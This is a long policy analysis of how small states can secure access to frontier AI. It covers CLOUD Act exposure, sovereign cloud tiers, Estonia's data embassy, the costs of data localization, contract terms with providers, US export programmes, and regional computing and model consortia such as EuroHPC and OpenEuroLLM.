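In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for an email account whose contents Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the Stored Communications Act did not reach data abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) in March 2018. The act requires technology companies to comply with such warrants wherever the data are stored (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

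Under the central clause of the US CLOUD Act, quoted by the lawyers Bitkower and Orpett, a provider must disclose what is in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. The clause covers communications services and "remote computing services", which American law defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public. That definition seems to include AI APIs. Investigators still need a warrant from an American judge, based on probable cause, to obtain the contents of communications. If a company can't decrypt the data it holds, the act doesn't require it to break the encryption, so a hospital can protect its archive by holding the keys itself.

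The US CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel a warrant that would make it break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For data from a small state without an agreement, the provider has to rely on judges' general discretion to respect foreign law.

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass certain public-sector data to the US government without French consent. Schools and town halls entrust these data to the company through the state's purchasing body. He added that such a transfer had never happened, as heise online's *Not sovereign* reports. Microsoft had promised European customers by contract that their data would stay in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't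 protect French data from US government access*. That promise is compatible with his answer, because a company can keep data in Europe and still have to copy some of them when a judge orders it to.

His answer shows that French public data are legally exposed, but not that anyone has exploited this. Allies still take the exposure seriously. Chatham House cites a Canadian government white paper from November 2025, which warned that Canada's data sovereignty is at risk if another country claims and exercises legal control over data stored there.

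The senators were especially critical of France's national health data platform, which gives researchers patient data for work that includes AI. The government chose Microsoft to host it in 2019. The French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* reports that a French host seemed to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for only two years, but it was still the host six years later because nobody had carried out the exit plan. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that a 2026 National Assembly inquiry called the platform a failure on every count and found that the exit had only recently begun. If France, with its own cloud industry, took this long to start moving one platform, a small state should not count on leaving quickly.

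### Three tiers of sovereign cloud

American cloud companies responded to these worries by offering sovereign clouds, which limit where data is stored, who operates the machines or who holds the encryption keys. Meinhardt and colleagues sort them into three tiers. Amazon's European cloud has its own row in the table because it differs from the other second-tier services.

| Type | Owner | Operator | Who could suspend it |
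|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary cloud with extra controls | American company | The same company | The company, or the US government through it |
| 2. Partner-operated cloud | Usually a local company, using American technology | The local company | The operator; the American supplier can withhold updates |
| 2. AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries | Staff who live in the EU | The subsidiaries, under pressure from their American parent |
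| 3. Disconnected cloud | Depends on the contract | Security-cleared local staff | The operator; the supplier can withhold updates and repairs |

The first tier includes customer-held encryption keys and guarantees about where data are processed. Microsoft and Amazon also promise compensation if they disclose data in violation of European privacy law. This would help a hospital financially, but it would not undo the disclosure of a patient's record.

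In the second tier, a local company operates the cloud, so that orders to hand over data go to it instead of the American provider. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, runs Microsoft's. An American judge can order Google to hand over data it controls, but the arrangement is meant to leave Google without control of any customer data. This protection weakens if S3NS's engineers need Google's help to fix faults, because Google may temporarily regain access. Amazon offers less legal protection than the partner-operated clouds because the parent company still owns the operator.

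The third tier runs on the customer's premises or in a secure site, sometimes without an internet connection. Most buyers are armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The local company DNeX operates such a system in Malaysia, and a joint venture called Clarence runs Google's disconnected cloud in Luxembourg, a country of about 700,000 people. This tier protects best against a sudden cutoff, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. Many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because they depend heavily on American suppliers.

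Sovereign clouds cost more than ordinary ones and are harder to operate, but the Stanford survey doesn't give the price difference. The previous section's figures for Estonia's civil service provide a rough limit on how much extra would be worth paying. Renting Kimi K3 from an ordinary host would cost about $2.5 million a year, and running it on the state's own machines about $4 million. A sovereign cloud that charged 20 percent more than the ordinary host would cost about $3 million. If it charged over 60 percent more, Estonia could run the model on its own machines for less, with no foreign operator.

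OpenAI offers another kind of local hosting through its OpenAI for Countries programme. About half of the programme's 18 partnerships involve Stargate, OpenAI's project for large data centres, some of which could run its models in the partner country. Such a data centre can satisfy a localization law, but OpenAI still owns the models and decides whether to build it. The company has shelved its British project and distanced itself from one in Norway.

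### Home law on foreign soil

Estonia has also done the opposite of localization by storing state data abroad. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to place a "data embassy" in a Luxembourg state data centre. Estonia controls the servers and, as with an embassy, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room or search the equipment without Estonia's permission. The room holds copies of ten critical databases, including the population, land and pension registers. If an invasion or a cyberattack destroyed the originals, the state could still establish who its citizens are and what they own.

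Ukraine's experience supports Estonia's reasoning. Ukrainian law required certain government data to stay on servers in the country until parliament changed it in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Agencies then copied their registers to clouds abroad while missiles were hitting Ukrainian data centres. A fire can do similar damage. In September 2025, one in a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 systems offline and destroyed a file store for civil servants that had no outside backup. An island state that has only one data centre and is exposed to hurricanes has even more reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

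A data embassy lets a state store data abroad under a treaty that keeps it outside the host country's jurisdiction. Luxembourg, for example, has promised not to use its power over the building, so the protection depends on Luxembourg keeping that promise and on the security of its data centre. The same contract with an American cloud company in Luxembourg would give much less protection, because Luxembourg can't waive American jurisdiction over the company.

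Estonia could put an eight-chip server with an open-weight model beside the databases in its Luxembourg data embassy, and officials could use it if the machines in Tallinn failed. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets data in its cloud centres remain under the law of the customer's country, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would create several kinds of data embassy for AI. Small states could therefore have a choice of hosts, although a Gulf monarchy's promise not to access their data may be harder to rely on than Luxembourg's.

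### What localization costs

The best-known estimate is *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014) by Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. They estimated how much data rules lower productivity in data-intensive industries, then put the losses into a model of world trade. Proposed or enacted rules would reduce GDP by 0.1 percent in India, 0.5 percent in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Vietnam. These figures cover whole packages of data rules, including privacy duties, so the storage requirement alone would reduce GDP by less.

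Leviathan Security Group, an American consultancy, compared prices in 2015 and found that in many countries considering localization, companies confined to local servers would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing. A 2021 study by Cory and Dascoli at ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, used regressions on an index of data restrictions. A one-point rise in a country's index was associated with a 7 percent fall in trade output, 2.9 percent lower productivity and 1.5 percent higher prices in data-intensive industries over five years. Countries that restrict data often restrict other trade too, so it is hard to say how much of this the data rules caused.

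All three studies are older than today's AI services. The least populous country in the ECIPE study is South Korea, with about 50 million people. The ECIPE model also assumes that companies pay the extra cost and keep operating, but a provider facing an expensive rule in a small market can leave.

A rough calculation suggests that a provider's willingness to comply depends on the size of the market. Suppose a law requires an AI provider to run its model in the country on a group of 64 accelerators, half as many as in Estonia's reserve, at a cost of about $2 million a year. If a tenth of the population subscribes at $20 a month, the provider would take in $31 million a year in Estonia and might well comply. In the island state of 60,000 people, it would take in $1.4 million, so it would lose money even before counting the cost of developing the model. It would also have to send the model's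 weights, its most valuable file, to a small foreign data centre that it may not trust. A strict law could therefore cut the island off from frontier AI even without US restrictions.

### Location, jurisdiction and control

Hosting a data centre gives a state jurisdiction over it, but not always exclusive jurisdiction. Estonian police can enter a data centre in Tallinn, and an Estonian court can fine the company that runs it. But if the company is American, a judge in Virginia can also order it to hand over data under the CLOUD Act, wherever the server is. A state gets something close to exclusive jurisdiction only when a domestic company owns and operates the machines and no foreign supplier can log in to them.

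Data localization gives a state jurisdiction over data, but not control over whether a foreign model keeps running. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, it did so for every customer, so a hospital with its data in Frankfurt lost the model along with one whose data were in Virginia. The Frankfurt hospital could still read its records. A local court could have forbidden anyone to access them, but it could not have made a company in San Francisco run a model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on an expert workshop held five days after the order, reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch". A model hosted in a disconnected cloud would physically have kept running, though a similar order might forbid the supplier to support it.

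Localization helps with two of the other tests, rule-making and exit. It strengthens rule-making because the state can inspect the data centre and punish an operator with local staff and assets. Vietnam's decree relies on this power when it requires uncooperative companies to open a local office. The same power makes it easier for a government to read its citizens' conversations, so a patient in a country with weak courts might reasonably prefer a server abroad. Localization can make exit easier because a hospital that keeps its records in the country can connect another model to them. It does not help anyone inspect or modify the model itself.

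Whether the island can afford a data-localization law depends on how much the law covers. A rule limited to a few sensitive registers costs little, and so does a rule for public bodies, like Indonesia's, if those bodies already have data centres. Extending the rule to every company and every kind of personal data would be ruinous for the island and, if Rwanda is a guide, hard to enforce.

Governments could get most of the benefit of data localization from a narrower rule. They could require hospitals and ministries to keep a complete, current copy of their records in the country, in a format that other software can read, and allow further copies abroad under suitable safeguards. At ten megabytes of text per person, health records for all 1.3 million Estonians would take up 13 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. The hospital in Tartu could then use its records with an open-weight model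 if a foreign model became unavailable, and Estonia could still keep its backup copy in Luxembourg.

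## Procurement and bargaining with providers

Even with its records stored in Estonia and an open-weight model as a backup, the hospital in Tartu will probably keep buying its everyday assistant from a foreign provider. The Estonian government can bargain over the terms. Its leverage is what the provider would lose if Estonia stopped buying, minus what the provider could recover by selling the same capacity to someone else.

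### What a small customer is worth

Estonia's civil service would pay about $8.5 million a year to send its 46 million annual requests to Fable 5 at the launch price. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so Estonia's payment would cover less than two hours of that spending. Adding subscriptions for a tenth of the population would bring the total to about $40 million, which would cover about nine hours.

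Estonia would matter even less to Nvidia. Governments are important customers as a group, but a single small state is not. The sovereign AI revenue that Meinhardt and colleagues report implies that Nvidia's total sales are about $214 billion a year, so Estonia's order for 128 accelerators would equal 19 minutes of sales.

When computing capacity is scarce, even these figures overstate a small state's leverage, because the provider can sell that capacity to another customer if the state leaves. But a provider may want a well-regarded digital government as a reference when selling to larger customers. That could be worth more than Estonia's fees, though nobody can reliably estimate its value.

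Small states therefore do best to ask for things that cost providers little. Keeping a retired model running for one customer on 64 accelerators would cost about $2 million a year. A provider might do that for a customer paying $8.5 million in fees, but not for the $390,000 that the island state of 60,000 people would pay at the same rate of use. Promising the island three months' notice before retiring a model would cost the provider almost nothing.

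### Terms to ask for

A contract binds the provider, but the provider has to obey its own government first.

| Term | What the provider can promise | Effect of an order from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and transition | Months of warning before it retires a model or closes an account | Overrides the promise |
| Fixed model version | No changes for a stated period without the customer's consent | Stops the fixed version too |
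| Portability | Export of prompts, logs, tests and fine-tuning examples | None on what the customer has already exported |
| Audit rights | Access for testers, and records of changes | Can delay or block access |
| Second supplier | No exclusivity, and a standard interface | Can stop both if both are American |
| Compensation | Refunds or damages | Usually none, unless the contract excuses the provider |

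Advance notice protects buyers against providers' ordinary commercial decisions. It would not have helped in June, because Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, but commercial decisions are far more common than such letters. A fixed model version is useful to an office whose lawyers have approved the letters a model writes and don't want to check them all again after an update.

Portability is the most dependable of these terms, but it doesn't cover the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. The tax office should instead insist on owning its 20,000 letters and approved replies, in a format that other software can read. It could then use them to fine-tune an open-weight model for less than $200 in computing.

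Audit rights depend on both the provider and its home government. Britain's AI Security Institute received access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and published an evaluation in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic also offered the European Union access after talks. But an early-access clause for testers can't prevent requests like the one the White House made in September, for US agencies to test new models before the British institute did.

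Compensation would cover little of the damage. An outage like June's, if it hit all of Estonia's 20,000 officials, would waste about $9.6 million of working time, more than a year's fees. A refund for the 12 lost working days would come to about $440,000. Few providers would agree to pay compensation above the fees they receive, and most would want an exception for government orders. Estonia can at least pay monthly in arrears, so it never has to reclaim money for a service that has stopped.

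A second supplier can pay for itself. If Estonia sent a tenth of its requests to a European host running Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's prices, those requests would cost about $170,000 a year, compared with $850,000 on Fable 5. The saving would pay for several engineers to keep both connections working, and daily use would reveal faults before an emergency. A second American supplier would protect Estonia only from a price rise by one provider or a dispute with it.

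An American provider can do little more than promise to fight a government order in court, a promise Microsoft and Amazon have made in Europe. Only the US government could close the remaining gap, because no company can make commitments on its behalf. Lawfare suggests that the government offer partners clearer terms on suspension and a practical right to leave if American policy changes.

### What countries received from OpenAI

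OpenAI's national agreements show what governments obtain in practice. Of the 18 that Meinhardt and colleagues counted, six concern only education.

| Country | What it received | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu for secondary schools, starting with about 20,000 pupils in 2025 | Licence fees, and a national school system as a reference customer |
| Greece | A pilot of ChatGPT Edu in schools, and support for start-ups | Cooperation from its ministries, and a way into its schools |
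| Iceland | Better support for Icelandic in OpenAI's models | High-quality text in Icelandic |
| United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips, and a large data centre that can run OpenAI's models | Capital, energy, and a promise to finance American data centres at least as large as its own |

Estonia's and Greece's agreements are useful, but they are essentially subscriptions signed by ministers. Their public announcements include no notice period, fixed model versions or right to future models. Estonia has not given up much either, because its teachers could switch to another assistant fairly easily. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, made the most of a small budget by offering OpenAI text that it could not easily find elsewhere. But Iceland can use each text as leverage only once, because it can't take the text back after a provider has trained on it.

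Analysts disagree about how well the Emirates did. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that Abu Dhabi bargained from a strong position and won substantial concessions. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Emirates couldn't ask for much, because persuading Washington to let them have the chips at all was already hard. Both can be right, since the Emirates got far more computing than most countries could hope for, but in exchange for money and energy that most countries don't have. Leicht said in June, however, that none of the existing deals guaranteed access to frontier models.

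Deals have also failed for larger customers. Britain signed a technology agreement with the US government, but by Leicht's account the US brought food safety standards into the talks last December. OpenAI then backed away from its British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A government that signs with the US may have its AI supply tied to a trade dispute unrelated to AI, and one that signs with a company depends on that company's investment plans.

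Small states can also buy from companies other than OpenAI. In Honduras, which has just over ten million people, the Californian company MeetKai installed a national AI platform through Hondutel, the state telecoms company. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) presents this as a model for other exporters, because MeetKai gained regulatory standing and access to the government. Honduras gained a role for its own company, whose staff can learn to run the service, but it didn't gain control of the underlying technology.

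### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes ready-made AI packages. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) describes its strategy as a bet on embedding American technology deep in other countries' digital infrastructure. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to offer five layers together: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications.

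Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups. By then the programme was called American SI Exports, after the administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package that combines Salesforce's cloud architecture, its own and other companies' models, and software for running agents.

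A foreign government choosing from this menu can expect help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and perhaps a referral for federal financing. The call for proposals states that selection guarantees neither a licence nor financing. In return, the buyer accepts a package that excludes Chinese companies, even as local installers, and Chinese open-weight models. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model only in exceptional cases, and only for its home country. A Swiss package could in principle include Apertus if the US commerce secretary decided this served American interests.

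The call requires sellers to describe their security measures but not to promise buyers continued service or a way to leave. In February, Lawfare identified the same omissions in the administration's offer of "sovereign AI". A state that bought all five layers from one group would also find it much harder to switch than one that bought only a model.

Whether the programme adds anything depends on the buyer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could approve deals that companies would make anyway. That is a risk in India, where American cloud companies already compete for business. A poor country that these companies would otherwise ignore could benefit more, particularly from financing. Buyers don't have to take every layer, so Estonia could try to buy its accelerators through the programme and run Mistral's model on them.

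### Specialize, align, share or hedge

Individual contracts work better as part of a plan. The Chatham House paper sets out four strategies for middle powers, which differ mainly in where a country's leverage comes from.

A country that specializes tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did with ASML's lithography machines. Chatham House advises governments to look for existing strengths, concentrate on one or two, and screen foreign takeovers. As a warning, it cites DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million and that now makes Gemini. Specializing offers the most durable leverage, but nobody knows which companies will matter in the 2030s, and a small state can absorb the losses from only a few wrong guesses.

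A small state can commit itself to one country that produces frontier AI in exchange for better access, as the United Arab Emirates did. This is quick and comparatively cheap, but Chatham House calls it a bet that the larger partner will stay willing and able to supply, and recommends written terms on when either side may suspend the arrangement. Countries can also pool their money and bargain together, as members of the European Union do.

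Hedging means combining several foreign suppliers with domestic systems for the most sensitive work. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American clouds but also pays for Japanese-language models. Chatham House recommends that hedging governments require compatible systems in every AI purchase, set money aside for an emergency, and negotiate with a replacement supplier in advance. It adds that hedging can make every supplier's government suspicious and that it takes skilled staff. Hedging is therefore feasible for Singapore but not for an island with only one computer technician.

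For a state like Estonia, a limited hedge seems best, with American models for most work, a European host as a second supplier, and stored model weights for emergencies. Such a state relies too heavily on the United States for its security to be truly neutral between the countries that produce frontier models. The terms it can get from American providers therefore matter a great deal.

### Leicht's case for importing the best models

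Leicht's *Import Imperatives* is the fullest case for relying on American frontier AI under negotiated terms. It argues that companies with weaker models lose business to those with better ones, that AI-written appeals and filings may overwhelm a government without good AI, and that attackers will use the best models they can steal or jailbreak. It concludes that a country needs models at or near the frontier and, since it can't build them, has to import them.

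The argument's first step is too general for a small state, since most government casework doesn't get harder as models improve. But an exporter in Tallinn may well compete with foreign firms that have better AI, so the argument applies to more of the economy than of the civil service.

Leicht considers the usual ways of importing AI too unreliable for something so important. Open-weight models trail the frontier and developers may stop releasing them, while young companies keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate long-term framework agreements with developers. These agreements would set conditions for the contracts that government offices and private firms sign.

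These agreements should address three risks, given here from least to most severe. First, a provider may raise prices or sell a weaker version of its model, which a country can resist by keeping its applications able to use other models. Second, a provider may ration computing power in a shortage, as oil exporters restrict supply, so customers need capacity from several companies and countries. Third, a provider may cut a country off altogether, a risk that Leicht concedes no country can avoid entirely. He recommends secure domestic machines for national security work and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

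Few governments can pay for such promises with fees, so Leicht proposes offering computing capacity instead. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he writes that a country could offer a site, funding, electricity or political tolerance for an American company's data centre in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. He told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. Under the guarantee he has in mind, any model on general sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country.

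Hosting a data centre can give a small state more leverage over a provider than its fees do. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, a thousand times Estonia's yearly fees. Leicht recommends that countries sign agreements with companies rather than with the US government, partly because of Britain's experience. A company with billions invested abroad would also have a reason to lobby against any order that made it break its contracts.

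### The objection from June 2026

Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that companies are powerless when the US government decides to act, as Anthropic was when it had to switch off Fable 5.

Leicht, speaking while the model was unavailable, called the episode a "red herring" because Americans had lost Fable 5 too, so access was still equal. Parity is meant to prevent American companies from having a model that everyone else lacks. He thinks this is unlikely for models on general sale, because a government that considered a model very dangerous would probably not let every American business use it.

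His reply is only partly convincing. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* supports it, suggesting that Washington may have wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls as a convenient tool. But the order applied only to foreigners. A provider that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans while cutting off foreigners, so parity would have failed immediately.

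The models' return also fits Leicht's distinction between mass-market and restricted models. Fable 5 returned to everyone at the same time, as parity would require, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations. Leicht had said that hosting a data centre would not be enough to get access to restricted models, because companies and agencies would also have to meet American standards on security and ties to China. A hosting agreement might therefore protect Estonian exporters who use a mass-market model, but it would not get Estonia's cyber agency the model it most needs.

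Another weakness in the proposal is that a data centre in Norway could go on serving Americans even if Washington barred Norwegians from using a model. Leicht argues that the United States would find it hard to go back on such a deal, because it would have to give up computing that American companies had already paid for. But those companies would lose nothing unless Norway had the right to cut the power, raise its charges or take over some of the machines. The contract would have to spell out that right, and a host that used it might scare off other investors.

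The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) lists durable access to imported AI among the questions middle powers have yet to answer. No country has tested Leicht's answer, though the November chip rule, which exempts American buyers, may make it easier to try.

### Assets other than money

An asset gives a state leverage if the other side needs it, would struggle to replace it, and believes the state could bear to withhold it. Some assets matter to providers and others to the US government, which can override the providers.

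Providers need electricity, and some small states can supply it more easily than others. Norway has fewer than six million people but uses about 15 gigawatts on average, mostly from its own hydropower, so a one-gigawatt data centre would increase its consumption by around 7 percent. Estonia uses about 0.9 gigawatts, so the same data centre would more than double its consumption. When OpenAI pulled back from its Norwegian project, Microsoft stepped in, which shows that the site is valuable to more than one company. Norway did not use the site's value to obtain guaranteed access, perhaps because, as Leicht says, the talks began before anyone felt an urgent need for it.

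A data centre site also has to be safe from attack. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes on the Emirates knocked out two of the three data centres in Amazon's cloud region there, disrupting banks and payments. A Nordic country can offer providers a lower risk of such strikes.

Minerals matter more to Washington, which had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The number shows that American officials want such deals, but also that most suppliers have competitors. A mining country could ask for access to AI when it negotiates a minerals agreement. If it carried out a threat to stop exports, the effect would be slow, and it would lose income from the first day.

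A position in the chip supply chain can be much stronger, since nobody can replace ASML's machines soon. However, Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington also has leverage over the same companies. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj cites Judith Dada's list of such assets, from South Korean memory to German industrial data, and calls each of them fragile on its own. The same is true of Switzerland's specialised suppliers. To use them as leverage, the government would have to persuade private companies to give up sales for the sake of its AI policy.

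Data are most useful for bargaining when the supply continues. In March, Ukraine's defence minister announced that the country would open millions of drone videos and other battlefield records to Ukrainian companies and allies for training AI. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes this as a way to gain strategic leverage. No other ally can offer anything similar, and last year's videos lose value as tactics change, so partners need to stay on good terms with Kyiv. Estonia has unusually complete health records, but it could not trade them without its patients' trust.

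Forethought proposes other ways to secure access, including heavy use of frontier AI, large investments in the companies once they go public, and support for American foreign policy. Heavy use by 1.3 million people gives a country little leverage over a provider. Norway's state fund, worth about two trillion dollars, could buy a significant stake, but a shareholder can't make a company disobey an export order. Leicht also mentions military bases. Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, which gives it a hearing with the government that issues export orders.

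The island state has none of these sources of leverage. It probably uses less than 20 megawatts of electricity, no laboratory is interested in its small collection of legal and tax records, and for some systems, as Shareef describes, it must choose between two vendors. Its yearly fees would cover little of the legal work needed to rewrite a provider's standard contract. A larger government may value its vote at the United Nations, but a software company will not.

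A small state can limit its dependence on a provider by choosing monthly contracts over five-year ones, refusing exclusivity, and copying its prompts and records to its own disk every week. It can also buy jointly with its neighbours, or ask for terms that the vendor has already given another government, which saves the vendor from drafting new ones. For a cyclone-warning system that only one vendor sells, the most valuable clause may be a right to keep running the installed version if the vendor leaves. The state should ask for this right before it signs, when the vendor could still lose the sale.

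## Regional consortia and shared projects

A single island state can't afford the legal work of rewriting a provider's contract, but ten might split the cost. States can pool four things, which differ greatly in cost and in how much agreement they require among members.

| What members pool | What they have to agree on | Governance it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | A specification and a negotiator | A lead buyer, and a framework contract that each member can use or ignore |
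| Computing | A site, and each member's share of the machine | An owner, rules for dividing time, and a court or arbitrator |
| A regional model | Languages, training texts and a licence | One team in charge of training, and weights that every member can keep |
| A frontier model | All of the above, and who may use the result | A treaty organisation with several years' money and a single management |

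Joint purchasing is the easiest regional project to arrange. In 2020 the European Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all 27 EU members and offered each country doses in proportion to its population, so Malta bought on the same terms as Germany. Members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States have bought medicines together since the 1980s.

Buying AI together would save the members of the Caribbean Community money on lawyers but give them little leverage over a company as large as Anthropic. The members other than Haiti have about seven million people. If they used Fable 5 as heavily as Estonia's civil service in the earlier example, they would pay about $46 million a year, enough to cover ten hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. They would have more influence over a small vendor of identity systems, because it might lose a dozen customers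 at once. Their contract should also include two suppliers, because otherwise one cutoff would affect every member.

### Shared computing in Europe

The most developed example of shared computing is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers so far and 19 "AI factories", centres that give small companies free help with AI. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU contributes up to €4.1 billion, and participating states must at least match its contribution.

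Small members have done fairly well. Luxembourg hosts an AI factory, and Lithuania planned one for €100 million, according to the news site L24. Malta, Cyprus and Iceland have "antennas", offices that connect local users to a machine in another country. Latvia has fewer than two million people and no machine the size of Finland's LUMI supercomputer, but the Latvian language technology company Tilde won two million GPU-hours on LUMI in an EU competition. Tilde used them to train an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the training alternated between equal shares for every language and shares that reflected how much text each one has, and that the model compares favourably with other multilingual models.

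The EU now wants up to seven much larger sites, called gigafactories, for about €30 billion ($35 billion). EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100s at a moderate site and 100,000 at a large one. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four moderate sites and three large ones, so all seven together would need the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s at a single site.

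Private consortia will build the gigafactories, and the EU and its members will promise to buy computing time from them. Most of the money is still uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion, which states must at least match, and that a further €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. In November the organisers gave bidders for the moderate sites until February 2027 because some states had not finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites should open within 18 months of selection.

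The regulation gives each state computing time in proportion to what it pays. Suppose a moderate site has €3 billion worth of computing equipment, and Estonia buys €5 million of time spread over five years. It would get one six-hundredth of the machine, or 125 accelerators. If the operator let Estonia use all its time in one block, it would have 7,500 accelerators for a month, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch by the earlier estimate. A domestic cluster at the same price would be far too slow to do that. But Estonia would have no time left on the shared machine for its everyday work, and a block of time there is no substitute for a fallback that has to start at short notice.

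The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, lists 18 member states that have signed the purchasing agreement. The list includes the three Baltic states but not Malta, Luxembourg or Cyprus, the EU's three smallest members.

### Regional models

OpenEuroLLM is the EU's best-known attempt at a shared model. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, whose 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* gives the budget as €37.4 million. The EU pays €20.65 million of that, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that the project had also received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines.

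OpenEuroLLM released its first official model in December 2026, almost two years after the project began. *Prelude 9B* describes a base model with 9 billion weights, trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The model can continue a text but not hold a conversation, although the partners plan to release a conversational version within weeks. English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of the training data. The rest covers some 35 other languages, which would have roughly 60 billion tokens each if it were divided equally. In the consortium's own tests, Prelude was consistently among the strongest open models on multilingual benchmarks.

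OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B is a modest result for 20 partners. Switzerland released Apertus 15 months earlier, with nearly eight times as many weights and twice the share of training text in languages other than English. One likely reason is that the Swiss team had a national supercomputer, while OpenEuroLLM had to apply for time on supercomputers run by others. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), its coordinator, Jan Hajič, called the shortage of computing a significant challenge. The consortium is now training a model with 32 billion weights, according to its *Prelude 9B* project page.

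A different group, including the universities of Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Paris-Saclay, trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a supercomputer in Barcelona, according to the University of Edinburgh. The model covers all 24 official EU languages, and *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes it as competitive with leading open models of similar size. Tilde, a single company, trained an even larger model. These few projects are not conclusive, but they suggest that countries should share a supercomputer and leave the training to a small team.

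OpenEuroLLM's partners work in nine countries, each with at least five million people. Norway and Finland have universities in the consortium, which tested its model, Prelude, in depth in their languages. Estonia and Malta have no partner, but like everyone else they can download Prelude, its training data and its code, under a licence that lets them train the model further.

Latam-GPT started with far less money. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project, which involves institutions from about 15 countries. News reports at the launch in February 2026 put the budget at about $550,000, mainly from CENIA and CAF, the regional development bank. This was enough because the developers continued training one of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. They describe the result as a foundation for local applications, not a rival to ChatGPT. Uruguay, with 3.4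 million people, gained a model with more information about the region at almost no cost. But Uruguay has no vote on the next version, which may again depend on Meta and Amazon.

### Two plans for middle powers

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, OECD.AI, proposes that countries other than the United States and China train a frontier model together. The members would share the cost of training, and each would receive the weights and run the model on its own machines.

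The article argues that the necessary resources already exist. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than those two. That figure includes people who grew up in Canada and now work in California, whom the project would have to hire back at Californian salaries. The computing capacity is also arriving later than the article expected. It forecast five gigafactories by 2027, but the first are now unlikely before mid-2028. It forecast the French supercomputer Alice Recoque for 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027.

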